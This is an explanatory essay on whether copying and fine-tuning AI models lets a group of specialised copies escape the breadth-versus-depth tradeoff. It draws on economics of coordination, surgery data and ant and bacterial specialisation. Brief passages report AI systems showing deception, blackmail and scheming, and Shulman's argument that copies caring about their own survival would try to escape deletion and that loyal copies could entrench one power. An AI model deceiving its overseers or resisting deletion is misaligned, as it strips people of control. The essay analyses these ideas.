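# Can an AI escape the tradeoff between breadth and depth by making specialised copies of itself?

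## The tradeoff between breadth and depth, and what copying changes

The tradeoff between breadth and depth is that a person, organism or machine that does many things tends to do each of them less well than a specialist does. A general practitioner, for example, knows less cardiology than a cardiologist. With AI, a developer can copy a trained model exactly and then train each copy further for a different field. The group of copies might then be as broad as a generalist and as deep as a set of specialists, even though no single copy is both.

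### Why breadth costs depth

The tradeoff has at least three causes. The first is learning time, since an hour spent on contract law can't also be spent on anatomy. The second is capacity, since a brain or neural network of fixed size can hold only a limited amount, and skills may compete for space. The third is design, since a feature that helps with one task can hinder another. However much an athlete practises, heavy shoulders will help in the shot put and hinder in the high jump.

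Surgery offers a human example. Sahni, Dalton and colleagues (2016), in *Surgeon specialization and operative mortality in United States*, studied 695,987 Medicare patients and the 25,152 surgeons who operated on them between 2008 and 2013. They defined a surgeon's specialisation in a procedure as its share of all the operations that surgeon performed. They adjusted for how often each surgeon did the procedure, to separate the effect of specialisation from that of practice. If practice alone counted, a surgeon who did 40 valve replacements among 100 operations should have better results than one who did 20 valve replacements and nothing else.

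Practice did not explain all of the difference between surgeons. In six of the eight procedures, patients of the most specialised quarter of surgeons were significantly less likely to die within 30 days than patients of the least specialised quarter. The reduction ranged from 15% for coronary bypass to 46% for valve replacement. The estimates for the other two procedures were in the same direction, but there were too few patients to be sure. So doing other operations seems to worsen a surgeon's results by more than the lost practice time would explain. Sahni and colleagues suggest muscle memory and less switching between tasks as possible reasons, but they tested neither and claim only an association. Surgeons with a talent for valve replacement, for example, may end up doing more of it.

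Ecologists make a similar claim about organisms, which Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) repeat in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*: a generalist has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. *Human athletes and the evolution of vertebrate locomotor performance* reports that this well-known "jack of all trades" principle has very little empirical support, and looks for evidence in decathlon, heptathlon and all-round skating results. Those results show tradeoffs and some evidence for the principle, but differences in overall quality between athletes can hide the tradeoffs. A superb decathlete runs faster and throws farther than a mediocre one, so running and throwing ability may appear to rise together across all athletes.

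Comparisons between AI models can mislead in the same way. The tradeoff concerns what a system could do with the *same* resources if it did less. It does not imply that a generalist loses to every specialist, so a large new model can beat a small, older specialist at the specialist's own task without contradicting the tradeoff.

### From the tradeoff to AI risk

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns its breadth. Few people feared the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion but could do nothing else. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes a 2014 passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom says the profound issues arise with machines that have enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board. One might reply that if breadth always reduces depth, such a machine would excel at nothing in particular, and general intelligence would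 give it less power than people fear. The technology writer Kevin Kelly draws a similar conclusion. According to The New Atlantis, he claims that humans do not have general-purpose minds and that AIs will not have them either.

Of the versions of the argument discussed here, the one by François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, has drawn the most detailed replies. In his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017), Chollet attributes the idea of an intelligence explosion to a misunderstanding of both intelligence and self-improving systems. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which an AI slightly better than humans at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still. Chollet worked out the part about breadth at length in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

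Chollet's argument begins with the "no free lunch" theorem. Any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm can therefore beat chance on some problems only by fitting them, which makes it worse on others. Chollet notes, however, that the theorem gives equal weight to all conceivable problems, and the problems that actually arise in our universe are nothing like an even sample of these.

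Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People's results in sprinting, swimming and throwing correlate, much as their scores on different intelligence tests do, and a statistician could extract a general factor of fitness from them. That wouldn't mean a fit person could handle any physical task, since the human body can't function at the bottom of the sea or almost anywhere else in the universe. Chollet argues that the intellect is also specialised, though surprisingly broad for something that evolved to solve a few problems. People can find near-optimal short routes through a small set of points almost at a glance, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. They navigate well in two dimensions, tolerably in three and effectively not at all in four.

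This should give less comfort than the slogan "there is no general intelligence" suggests. Chollet concludes that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, which may be wide or narrow. He explicitly allows that engineers may build systems with a wider range than the human one, or systems that generalise better within it.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, go further and deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. Their favourite example is chess, where Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is bad by the standard of ordinary software. They argue that people think they are general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given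 enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits a person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They also argue from resources that AI developers should aim for specialists. If a finite amount of energy is spread over infinitely many tasks, the share of each task goes to zero, so a system that concentrates its energy on a few tasks will do better at those. This argument is sound against literal universality. It is much weaker against an AI that is expert in every field people care about, because that list is long but finite, and because tasks do not each need a separate share. Arithmetic learned for physics, for example, is also useful in accounting. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have structure in common. It hurts when the tasks compete for capacity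 or pull the network in conflicting directions, an effect known as negative transfer. No theorem settles which effect dominates, so the question has to be tested by experiment.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, called the theorem trivial and saw the 2017 essay's use of it to argue for limits on AI as a poor sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The reply works through an example with a biased coin.

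If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, a predictor with 0.73 built in does as well as possible from the first flip, but it does badly with most other coins. Laplace's rule of succession starts with no information about the coin. After M heads and N tails, it puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is one half at the start, probably near three quarters after a dozen flips, and close to 73% after a couple of hundred. With a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, the rule's estimate would approach 7% instead. The general rule does slightly worse than the specialist early on, then nearly catches up. It can do so because coins, like most things in the real world, keep behaving much as they did before.

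This deals with no free lunch as an argument about the actual world, but not with capacity. Laplace's rule has only one number to learn, so nothing competes for room, and the only disadvantage of generality in the example is slower learning. The coin example therefore doesn't show whether a network of fixed size can be expert in law, surgery and chip design all at once.

The argument from the tradeoff to safety has another gap. A general AI might lose to the best chess program and still beat Carlsen. To replace people in every field, it only has to be better than the people in each one, not better than every specialised machine that someone might build.

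### Three claims that people run together

"AI will be best at everything" can mean that one model is best at everything, that a group of its copies is best at everything because a different copy excels in each field, or that such a group acts as effectively as one agent would. A hospital illustrates the differences. No doctor on its staff is the best at everything, but the staff may include an excellent surgeon for each operation. The hospital may still harm patients because one department's notes never reach another.

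The arguments from capacity and from no free lunch are about a single system, so they still apply to each copy. A copy trained for surgery is a network of the same size as the original, and it may well have become worse at law. Copying directly affects the breadth of the group. Chollet grants in a footnote of *On the Measure of Intelligence* that pooling people over time makes humanity more general than any individual. He adds that the gain is incremental and stays well short of universality, but a group of AIs would not need universality to outdo people at human work. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that folds both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist unless it recovers specialisation internally, for example by routing each query to a dedicated part of the network. A group of specialised copies does this with whole models instead of parts.

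None of this shows that the group would act like one agent. MIRI says it matters little whether a system is a hundred agents or one, if its behaviour is coherent and goal-directed as seen from outside. Making a hundred copies doesn't ensure that they will behave this way together. Goldfeder and colleagues write that specialists need coordination that is "engineered rather than assumed".

George (2026), in the preprint *The Scarcity Theory of Specialization*, draws a similar distinction, starting from human specialisation. He argues that specialisation makes efficient use of people's limited memory and time, coordinates social life and certifies who knows what. AI removes the first of these functions but leaves the other two. In his view, today's large general models also show that breadth and depth can grow together once memory and time are less scarce. That may be right, but the decathlon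 problem applies, because a bigger model that improves at everything does not show what a model of that size could have done with a narrower job.

### What it means to copy and specialise a model

These models are neural networks, and a network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers set during training. Developers train a network by giving it examples or tasks and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. Anyone with the file of weights can then copy it, and the copy is the same model. People can't be copied this way, so a hospital that wants a second surgeon as good as its first has to wait years for someone to learn.

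An *instance* is one running copy of a model. It has its own instructions and its own working memory, which is roughly the text it is currently processing. Many instances can run from the same weights at once, with one reading contracts while another debugs software. What an instance works out is lost when it stops, unless it or someone else saves a record.

A developer can turn a *generalist*, a model meant to do well across many fields, into a *specialised copy* without changing its weights. For example, an instance given instructions for reviewing leases, notes on past leases and a tool for searching case law is a specialist of a kind. This is quick to do and easy to undo, but the network has not learned any more law.

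*Fine-tuning* goes deeper, because it changes what the weights encode by training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples or tasks. The developer may adjust all the weights, which produces a second full-sized model, or may keep them fixed and train a small set of added weights called an *adapter*. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA keeps this table fixed and trains two thin tables, for example one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. Multiplying them together gives a correction of the same shape as the original table, which is added to it. The two thin tables hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original. An adapter for legal work and another for surgery can therefore share one underlying model.

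Fine-tuning can train a model to imitate worked examples. It can also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. A program or judge called a *verifier* scores each attempt. For software, a set of tests will often serve. A good verifier is much harder to find for legal strategy or medical advice, and training against a bad one teaches the model to produce whatever that verifier scores highly, even if the work is poor.

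*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns to approximate the teacher's behaviour but does not receive its weights, as a copy would. It can therefore be smaller than the teacher or learn from several specialised teachers in turn, which copying does not allow.

Copying eases some causes of the tradeoff more than others. It helps most with learning time, because copies can study law and surgery in parallel, though somebody still has to pay for the computation of both. It helps partly with capacity, because each copy can give more of its weights to its own field, but its network is no bigger than the original's. It hardly changes design, since copies of a language model share its architecture. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that Goldfeder and colleagues treat as the archetype of a specialist, owed its success to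 architectural choices made for the task as well as to its training. Further training will not give a copy of a chatbot that architecture, although the copy could run AlphaFold as a tool.

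## The case that copying escapes the tradeoff

Someone who thinks copying escapes the tradeoff can accept that no single network of fixed size will be best at everything, because the claim is about the group. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. A developer pays for expertise once, by training a model, and can then copy the trained model very cheaply.
2. Each copy can specialise without making any other copy narrower.
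3. Copies of one model start with the same aims and background knowledge, so they cooperate more easily than human specialists do.
4. Developers can return what each copy learns to a common model, and make the next copies from that.

If all four hold, a group of copies can match specialists in every field at once, act much like a single agent, and improve as a whole when any member learns something.

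The premises support different parts of this conclusion. The group is both broad and deep as long as one copy can specialise without affecting the others. If the copy trained for surgery gets worse at law, the legal copy is unaffected. Cheap copying makes a large group affordable, though a rich enough developer could also train every specialist from scratch. Whether the group acts like one agent depends on whether the copies share aims and background. If the copies can't return what they learn to a common model, the developer still has a group of experts, but what each copy learns stays in that copy.

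### Paying for expertise once

The premise about cost has the clearest support. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen, according to *Train once, deploy many* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends. Epoch AI concludes that developers can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person.

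Epoch AI also expresses this advantage as a formula. Let T be the computation used to train a model and I the computation used to run it. Epoch AI assumes that doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies are at work. It also assumes that a developer can trade one kind of computation for the other, so that dividing T by some number x and multiplying I by x^c leaves output unchanged. Setting x = T makes any combination of T and I equivalent to one unit of training and I × T^c units of running, so output is proportional to I × T^c. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling both kinds of computation quadruples output, since there are twice as many copies and each is twice as productive.

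Epoch AI notes that the swap works only within limits, often a few orders of magnitude, and that rising output may lower prices. For groups of specialists, the assumption about doubling I matters more. It treats copies as separate workers whose outputs add up. That is reasonable for ten thousand copies answering unrelated questions, but ten thousand copies designing one aircraft have to fit their work together. Because the formula leaves out cooperation, it can't show that copies cooperate efficiently.

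The cost of specialist training also limits how finely a developer can divide work among copies, because fewer copies share that cost when the speciality is narrow. If the training costs $1 million, it comes to $100 per copy when 10,000 copies use it, but $100,000 per copy when the speciality is so narrow that only ten are ever needed.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, included specialised copies in his definition of "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), and repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He expects that the resources used to train such a model could run millions of instances of it, which could work separately or together, "perhaps with different subpopulations fine-tuned" for particular tasks. But by his definition each instance is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, so the group would be formidable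 even without specialisation.

### Patel's fully automated firm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), combines all four premises to describe a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked at Epoch AI and who co-founded Mechanize. Patel has invested in Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. He assumes the AIs can do basically anything a person can, and asks what else they gain from being software. He was 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

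Patel argues that a firm with one outstanding AI engineer could run a million copies of it, each with all of its judgment and tacit knowledge. The firm could also copy a whole team whose skills fit together, like the early staff of SpaceX, and put the copies to work on a thousand projects at once. Copying a team is a stronger idea than copying individuals because it also copies the members' ability to work together. When a company hires a human specialist, that person and the existing staff have to learn to do this. A copied team would have learned it once, before copying, just as it would have been trained once, although each copy would still have to adapt to its own project.

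Management changes too. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees. Patel imagines copies of an AI Pichai replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers and working from the same vision. He claims that this would remove the principal-agent problem, which arises when employees pursue their own interests instead of their employer's. (He makes an exception for shareholders, who would know far less than the AIs running their company and so would find them harder to supervise.)

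In a conversation with Patel and Besiroglu, *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Erdil gave a reason why the copies would be loyal to the firm. A developer can fine-tune an AI to have suitable preferences, whereas an employer can only select workers who already have them. Patel replied that large organisations suffer less from bad incentives than from the difficulty of sharing information. Erdil agreed, but added that a common vision may matter so much in human firms partly because it makes up for bad incentives. If Patel is right, perfect loyalty would solve only a minor part of the problem, and most of the advantage of copies would have to come from better communication.

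Developers also probably cannot set preferences as reliably as Erdil suggests. Amodei describes training an AI to follow instructions as more an art than a science, and says AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and scheming.

Patel's firm centres on a much larger model, which he calls mega-Sundar. It constantly distils smaller specialised copies of itself and takes back what they learn. Patel compares this to Tesla's driving software, which improves with data from millions of drivers. He expects better ways to combine what the copies learn than averaging their weight updates. The copies might write summaries, pass their internal representations directly to one another, or have their insights added to the central model through precise edits to its weights. He predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", though he grants in a note that words may remain useful because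 speakers must compress a thought to put it into words. Whether a model can reabsorb specialised skills without losing others is an empirical question.

Distillation makes the premise about shared aims harder to defend. A distilled model only approximates the model it learns from, so Patel's specialised workers are not exact copies of mega-Sundar. The aims they share with it would have to survive both distillation and specialist training.

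Patel expects the copies to have different skills but share most facts. Complex skills and tacit knowledge seem to need many parameters (weights), so a small model can't hold them all. Facts need fewer. Patel points out that Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, already contains more knowledge of both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has. He suggests that a human-level model might have more than a trillion parameters, and that most known facts would eventually fit in far fewer than 7 billion. On those figures, the facts would take up less than 0.7% of the model, so a copy specialised in plumbing would save little space by dropping its knowledge of physics.

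If this is right, specialised copies would understand one another better than human specialists do. For example, a copy trained in surgery would still know what a lawyer means by negligence. But the figures are guesses, and a copy that knows more than a non-expert may still not know the facts that only experts need.

Patel also concedes the point about capacity. He makes his specialists narrow because a small network can't hold every complex skill. Mega-Sundar can hold more because it is bigger, and he suggests Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running it. It may surpass every small specialist, but as a very large generalist it is still subject to the tradeoff, even if the group as a whole escapes it.

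In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel still expected AIs that copy and merge what they learn within a decade or two, but wrote that current AIs had no reliable, efficient way to learn the skills specific to a company or job. His example was a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A developer could easily train a model to do this, but training another one for every laboratory's way of preparing slides would not be worth the money. Patel concluded that a useful AI worker has to learn on the job, as a person does, and thought AIs might need another five to ten years to do this at a human level.

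He also reports Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents might do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches by distillation. Patel expects diminishing returns from this. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might learn almost nothing new. Copies in different fields would presumably repeat one another's experience less often than a million consultants would, but the shared model would have to absorb a wider range of skills, with less room for each.

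### Shulman's superorganisms

Patel says little about why copies would keep serving a common purpose. Carl Shulman (2010) offers an argument that they would in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. Emulations, which nobody has yet made, are software models of human brains detailed enough to behave as the original people would. Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

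Emulations willing to be deleted would be much more productive. Human performance varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction. The owner of an emulation could save it at its most alert, run a copy for a short task, then delete that copy and start a fresh one. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. The owner could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. A member of a superorganism would accept this arrangement, whereas an emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape.

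Shulman does not assume that copies would agree, since two copies of a selfish person might each look after themselves, but he suggests several ways they could come to share a purpose. Some people think that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not a particular body, and they might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, as long as a copy made the night before carries on. Others would die for a cause, as some soldiers do. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to make them care about one another. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A will usually get more of what it wants if B and C also care equally about each other.

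As owners made more copies, competition would push wages down towards the cost of the hardware that each emulation runs on. A lineage with even a modest advantage in productivity could then outbid the others for hardware, until superorganisms made up most of the population. Shulman thinks this would happen unless global governance were strong enough to prevent it. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Shulman draws on, has disputed how much such groups would gain.

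Shulman relies on testing and short lives to keep the copies loyal. The owner would put copies of one saved emulation through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect their software directly. If they passed, every later copy of that saved state would start with the same motives. Copies' values might change as their experiences diverged, so the owner would delete each copy after a limited time and replace it with a fresh one.

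This method conflicts with the premise that the group can pool what its members learn. A legal copy that restarts from the same saved state every morning stays loyal but forgets the previous day's case. Shulman allows the owner to save a new version after a copy has learned something useful, but the experience that taught the copy may also have changed its values, so the owner would have to repeat the tests on each new version. Written notes avoid some of this trouble because a fresh copy can read them without inheriting the rest of their author's experience, though they can also pass on a bad idea.

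Shulman infers that superorganisms would make it easier for a single power to control the world. An owner could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with billions of identical, loyal copies, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents. This would be disastrous if the owner's values were bad, and might lead to a permanent totalitarian state. But such a power might instead enforce a liberal constitution, or reduce the risk from weapons of mass destruction by enforcing a ban on them.

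Deterrence would also weaken. Suppose one country could destroy another by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. People who each face a 90% chance of death have a strong reason not to strike, but a superorganism would have less reason to hold back because it could soon replace the copies it lost.

On the other hand, superorganisms might prevent a race in which every lineage has to adopt risky changes to its minds or lose its livelihood. Rival powers could use joint teams of inspectors to enforce a treaty. The teams would be made up of copies from each side, regularly restored to a saved state so that they couldn't take home what they had seen. Shulman, who calls his paper a very brief sketch, recommends carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations, since their values might shape everything that follows.

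Shulman meant the argument to apply to more than emulations. The abstract of his January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extends it to any intelligent software that people can cheaply copy. Copying, testing and restoring carry over well to language models. Restoring is already routine, because each new instance of a model starts from the same stored weights. There is less to gain from saving a model at its most alert, since stored weights don't get tired.

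The argument about motives applies less well to language models than to emulations. An emulation would have the character of one particular person. Amodei writes that language models absorb a vast range of humanlike motives and personas from the text used in their early training, and that later training is thought to select among these. He adds that models can behave differently in different circumstances, so a problem may not appear in tests. Instructions can also give instances with the same weights opposite goals, as when one negotiates for the buyer of a house and another for the seller.

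Competition also works differently for today's language models. Shulman's emulations need wages to keep existing, and the groups that cooperate best outbid the others. Language models don't pay for their own hardware. Developers and customers decide which models run, and they have reason to prefer models that serve them over models that serve one another.

### One genome, many specialists

A single body faces the tradeoff between breadth and depth. *Endoreduplication underlies body size variation in monomorphic ants* (2026) points out that a solitary insect can't look for food while it is securing shelter. But multicellular organisms and insect colonies get round the problem in much the way the escape argument describes, by producing several kinds of specialist from one genome.

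The bacterium *Anabaena*, for example, lives by photosynthesis, which releases oxygen. When usable nitrogen runs short, it makes its own from nitrogen gas with an enzyme called nitrogenase, which oxygen disables. *Single-Cell Measurements of Fixation and Intercellular Exchange of C and N* calls the two processes incompatible for this reason. *Anabaena* separates them by growing in chains, usually of dozens to hundreds of cells, in which a few cells make the usable nitrogen.

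*Anabaena, a multicellular model for cyanobacterial cell biology and biotechnology* (Flores, Luque and López-Igual, 2026) describes how about 5% to 10% of Anabaena's cells turn into specialists called heterocysts, which takes 18 to 20 hours in the laboratory. A heterocyst stops producing oxygen and grows a thick envelope that keeps most oxygen out. It also loses the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide, so it depends on its neighbours for carbon compounds and supplies them with nitrogen in return.

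The two kinds of cell remain very similar. *A Genome-Scale Metabolic Model of Anabaena 33047 to Guide Genetic Modifications* models the ordinary cell with 906 reactions and the heterocyst with 895, and the two share 892 of them. So a specialist can share nearly all its reactions with its neighbour and still be unable to do its neighbour's job. Adapters similarly rely on a small change being enough to make a specialist.

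Specialisation has drawbacks even here. A heterocyst can't change back or divide again. In some strains it also cuts out pieces of DNA that interrupt its genes, so its genome differs slightly from its neighbours'. The cells also have to coordinate, which they do through a small protein fragment that developing heterocysts release. It stops nearby cells from becoming heterocysts too, leaving most heterocysts 10 to 15 ordinary cells apart. Where there is no oxygen, the two jobs don't conflict in this way, and the ordinary cells of *Anabaena variabilis* make a second nitrogenase.

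Ant colonies divide work among whole bodies. *Neuropeptides specify and reprogram division of labor in the leafcutter ant* (Gilbert, Glastad and colleagues, 2024) studied a species that feeds on a fungus it grows on cut leaves, in colonies that can reach 8 million. The paper sorted the workers into four groups by head width. The largest defend the colony, the next size down cut and carry leaves, smaller ones look after the brood, and the smallest tend the fungus. Each group makes heavier use of its own set of more than 1,000 genes in the brain, rather than having different genes. *Taxonomy of African driver ants* reports that the heaviest worker in a single driver ant colony may weigh more than 160 times as much as the lightest.

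Yet *Large deformation diffeomorphic mapping of 3D shape variation* reports that only about 15% to 20% of ant species have physically distinct kinds of worker. In most species, workers can change jobs as they age or as the colony's needs change. Colony size seems to affect whether workers specialise physically. Among the fungus-growing ants in *Colony size predicts division of labour in attine ants*, colonies range from 16 workers to 6 million, and the leafcutters have both the largest colonies and the greatest variation in worker size. A colony of 16 has little use for a worker that can only guard the entrance. Similarly, a developer has little reason to create a speciality that hardly any copies would practise.

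Groups escaped the tradeoff long before AI, but AI copying adds two things. First, a copy inherits acquired skills. A genome carries instructions for growing a leafcutter ant but nothing that an experienced ant has learned. Gilbert and colleagues could switch leaf-cutting or brood care on or off by injecting signalling molecules called neuropeptides or suppressing the genes for them, but they were controlling behaviour that the species already had. A developer can train a model in a skill that no earlier model had, and every copy made afterwards will have it.

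Developers can also try to merge copies, which means combining the skills of two specialised copies in one model, by distillation or by working on the weights directly. A heterocyst, by contrast, can't become an ordinary cell again, and two ants can't combine their experience in one brain.

Ants, however, have the advantage of having evolved to cooperate. A sterile worker can pass on its genes only through relatives that reproduce, so natural selection has favoured workers that serve the colony. Language models did not evolve this way, and two copies with the same weights will cooperate only as far as their training and instructions lead them to.

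## The case that the costs return in the organisation

A group of specialised copies can include an expert in every field and still do poor work, because something has to divide the task, pass on what each expert finds and fit the results together. On this view, specialisation moves the tradeoff from the individual to the group, because when each member's job is narrower, a task needs more members and more effort to coordinate them. Economists developed this argument for human workers, and the dispute is over how much of it applies to copies.

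### How coordination limits specialisation

Adam Smith thought the size of the market was the main limit on the division of labour. A village, for example, can't keep a full-time watchmaker busy. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) argues that the cost of combining specialists is usually the tighter limit. Its example is that any large city has many paediatricians with much the same skills. If market size were the only limit, each of them could have specialised more narrowly.

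In their model, making a product requires a team to do every task in a continuous range. Workers start out identical, with the same amount of time, and differ only in what they learn. In a team of n, each worker does 1/n of the tasks, and so has n times as long for each task as someone who does everything. Workers spend part of that time learning the task and the rest doing it. Doubling the time therefore more than doubles the output, because the worker spends twice as long doing the task and is also better at it.

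Becker and Murphy then subtract a coordination cost, which rises with the number of specialists. It covers shirking, misleading information, breakdowns between one task and the next, and "hold-ups", in which a specialist whom the others can't do without demands a larger share. Net output per worker is

y = AH^γ n^θ − λn^β

Here A is the level of technology, H is general knowledge and γ is how much that knowledge helps. The exponent θ reflects how strongly learning a task raises productivity at it. The cost of coordination is λ, and β is how fast that cost grows with team size.

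For illustration, let AH^γ be 10, θ be one half and β be 1. The formula becomes y = 10√n − λn. Enlarging the team by one adds about 5/√n to each worker's output and λ to each worker's costs. The two are equal at the best team size, n = 25/λ².

| Coordination cost λ | Best number of specialists | Output per worker before coordination | Coordination cost per worker | Net output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
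| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 250,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Halving λ quadruples the best number of specialists and doubles what each one produces. But if λ is above zero, the team can become too specialised. With λ at 1, a team of 100 would produce nothing after coordination costs, while a person working alone would produce 9.

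The table also shows that coordination takes up half of output in every row, however efficient it is. At the best team size, its share is always θ/β, because a team that can coordinate more efficiently divides its work more finely. So a group of AI copies that spent half its computation on messages might still be coordinating very efficiently and specialising a great deal.

The limit exists only if β is larger than θ, so that costs eventually grow faster than gains. Otherwise the team should keep dividing its work until it runs out of workers or tasks. The limit can also be too high to matter. With λ at 0.01, the best team has 250,000 specialists, and there may not be that many useful specialities. So the tradeoff returns in the organisation only if coordination costs stop specialisation while narrower specialists would still be useful.

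Becker and Murphy support their model with examples rather than measurements. Most paediatricians don't specialise in one disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Doctors do specialise in childhood cancer and liver disease, which take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat. Historians could learn more about any one year by studying nothing else, but they would have to consult specialists in the years before and after, so they choose longer and more self-contained periods. Becker and Murphy admit that market size could also explain their examples, and that coordination could explain many of Smith's. The examples make the mechanism plausible, but they can't show how large λ is for people, let alone for copies of an AI model.

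### Channels and hierarchies

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave a simple reason why coordination costs grow with team size. If every member of a team of n has to coordinate with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 channels between them. Five people have 10 channels, 25 people have 300 and 100 people have 4,950. Each person has n − 1 colleagues to keep up with, so the burden per person grows roughly in proportion to team size, as in the λn of the example.

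But this count is close to a worst case, since few organisations need everyone to talk to everyone. If each person deals only with a manager and any subordinates, 100 people need just 99 channels. With fewer channels, though, messages have to pass through more people. When every manager has ten subordinates, 1,000 workers need three layers of managers, and a message between workers in distant departments may pass through five managers. Each of them may shorten it or leave out an important detail.

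*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why firms might accept this. In Garicano's model, it is costly to match a problem with someone who knows how to solve it, so production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest up to specialised problem solvers. An expert in rare faults can then serve many workers, who don't have to learn about those faults themselves. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's later survey, *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, reports that the small empirical literature has so far confirmed many of the main implications of such models.

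Copying weakens one reason for leaving rare faults to a few specialists. A firm teaches those faults to only a few workers because it has to pay to train each one, whereas a developer pays to train a model once and can then copy it. Passing rare problems up to a specialist model might still make sense if that model is much larger, because running it on easy problems would waste computation.

The matching problem remains in either case. If a pump in a chemical plant fails, the cause may be corrosion, a worn bearing or a software error. Some instance has to decide which specialised copy to ask, and the right choice may depend on knowledge that only the specialists have. Patel suggests that specialised copies would still share most facts. This would help, because an instance that knows the basics of every field can direct a question better than a worried parent can.

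### The burden of knowledge

In Becker and Murphy's model, greater general knowledge makes further specialisation worthwhile. If AH^γ rises from 10 to 20 in the example, the best number of specialists quadruples. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, looks for such an effect among inventors. He argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can respond by studying longer, which leaves less of their lives for inventing, or by learning a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues.

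Jones used records of 2.1 million patents granted in the United States between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, an increase of 35%, and it rose in all 36 technical fields he examined. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade. He measured specialisation by how often inventors working alone changed fields between patents, and that probability fell by about 6% per decade. The evidence on age is the least reliable, because he found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and those inventors were not a random sample.

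Communication got cheaper over those years, which could also explain the growth in teams, because Becker and Murphy's model implies that teams grow when coordination gets easier. But Jones also compared patents from the same period with each other. He estimated how much knowledge each patent built on by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents that built on more knowledge tended to have larger teams, and their inventors were less likely to change fields. A general fall in the cost of communication doesn't easily explain these differences.

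The age at first invention, however, was about 29 in nearly every field. Jones argues that this is because people won't study for many more years to enter a field that pays no better than others. In fields with more to learn, they instead learn a smaller part of the subject and rely more on teamwork.

Jones starts from the fact that people can't transfer knowledge the way they transfer property, because everyone is born knowing little and learns slowly. A copy of an AI model has the original's knowledge from the start, so a developer bears the burden of knowledge when it trains a model, and hardly any of it when it makes another copy.

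Jones's example of the microprocessor suggests that specialised copies might still have to hand work over to one another. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. According to the account Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. An AI with the skills of all three could have done the work without handing it over. If a developer instead trained one copy in architecture and another in chip design, it would have to arrange a handover much like the one the three men needed.

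### Hanson's reply to Shulman

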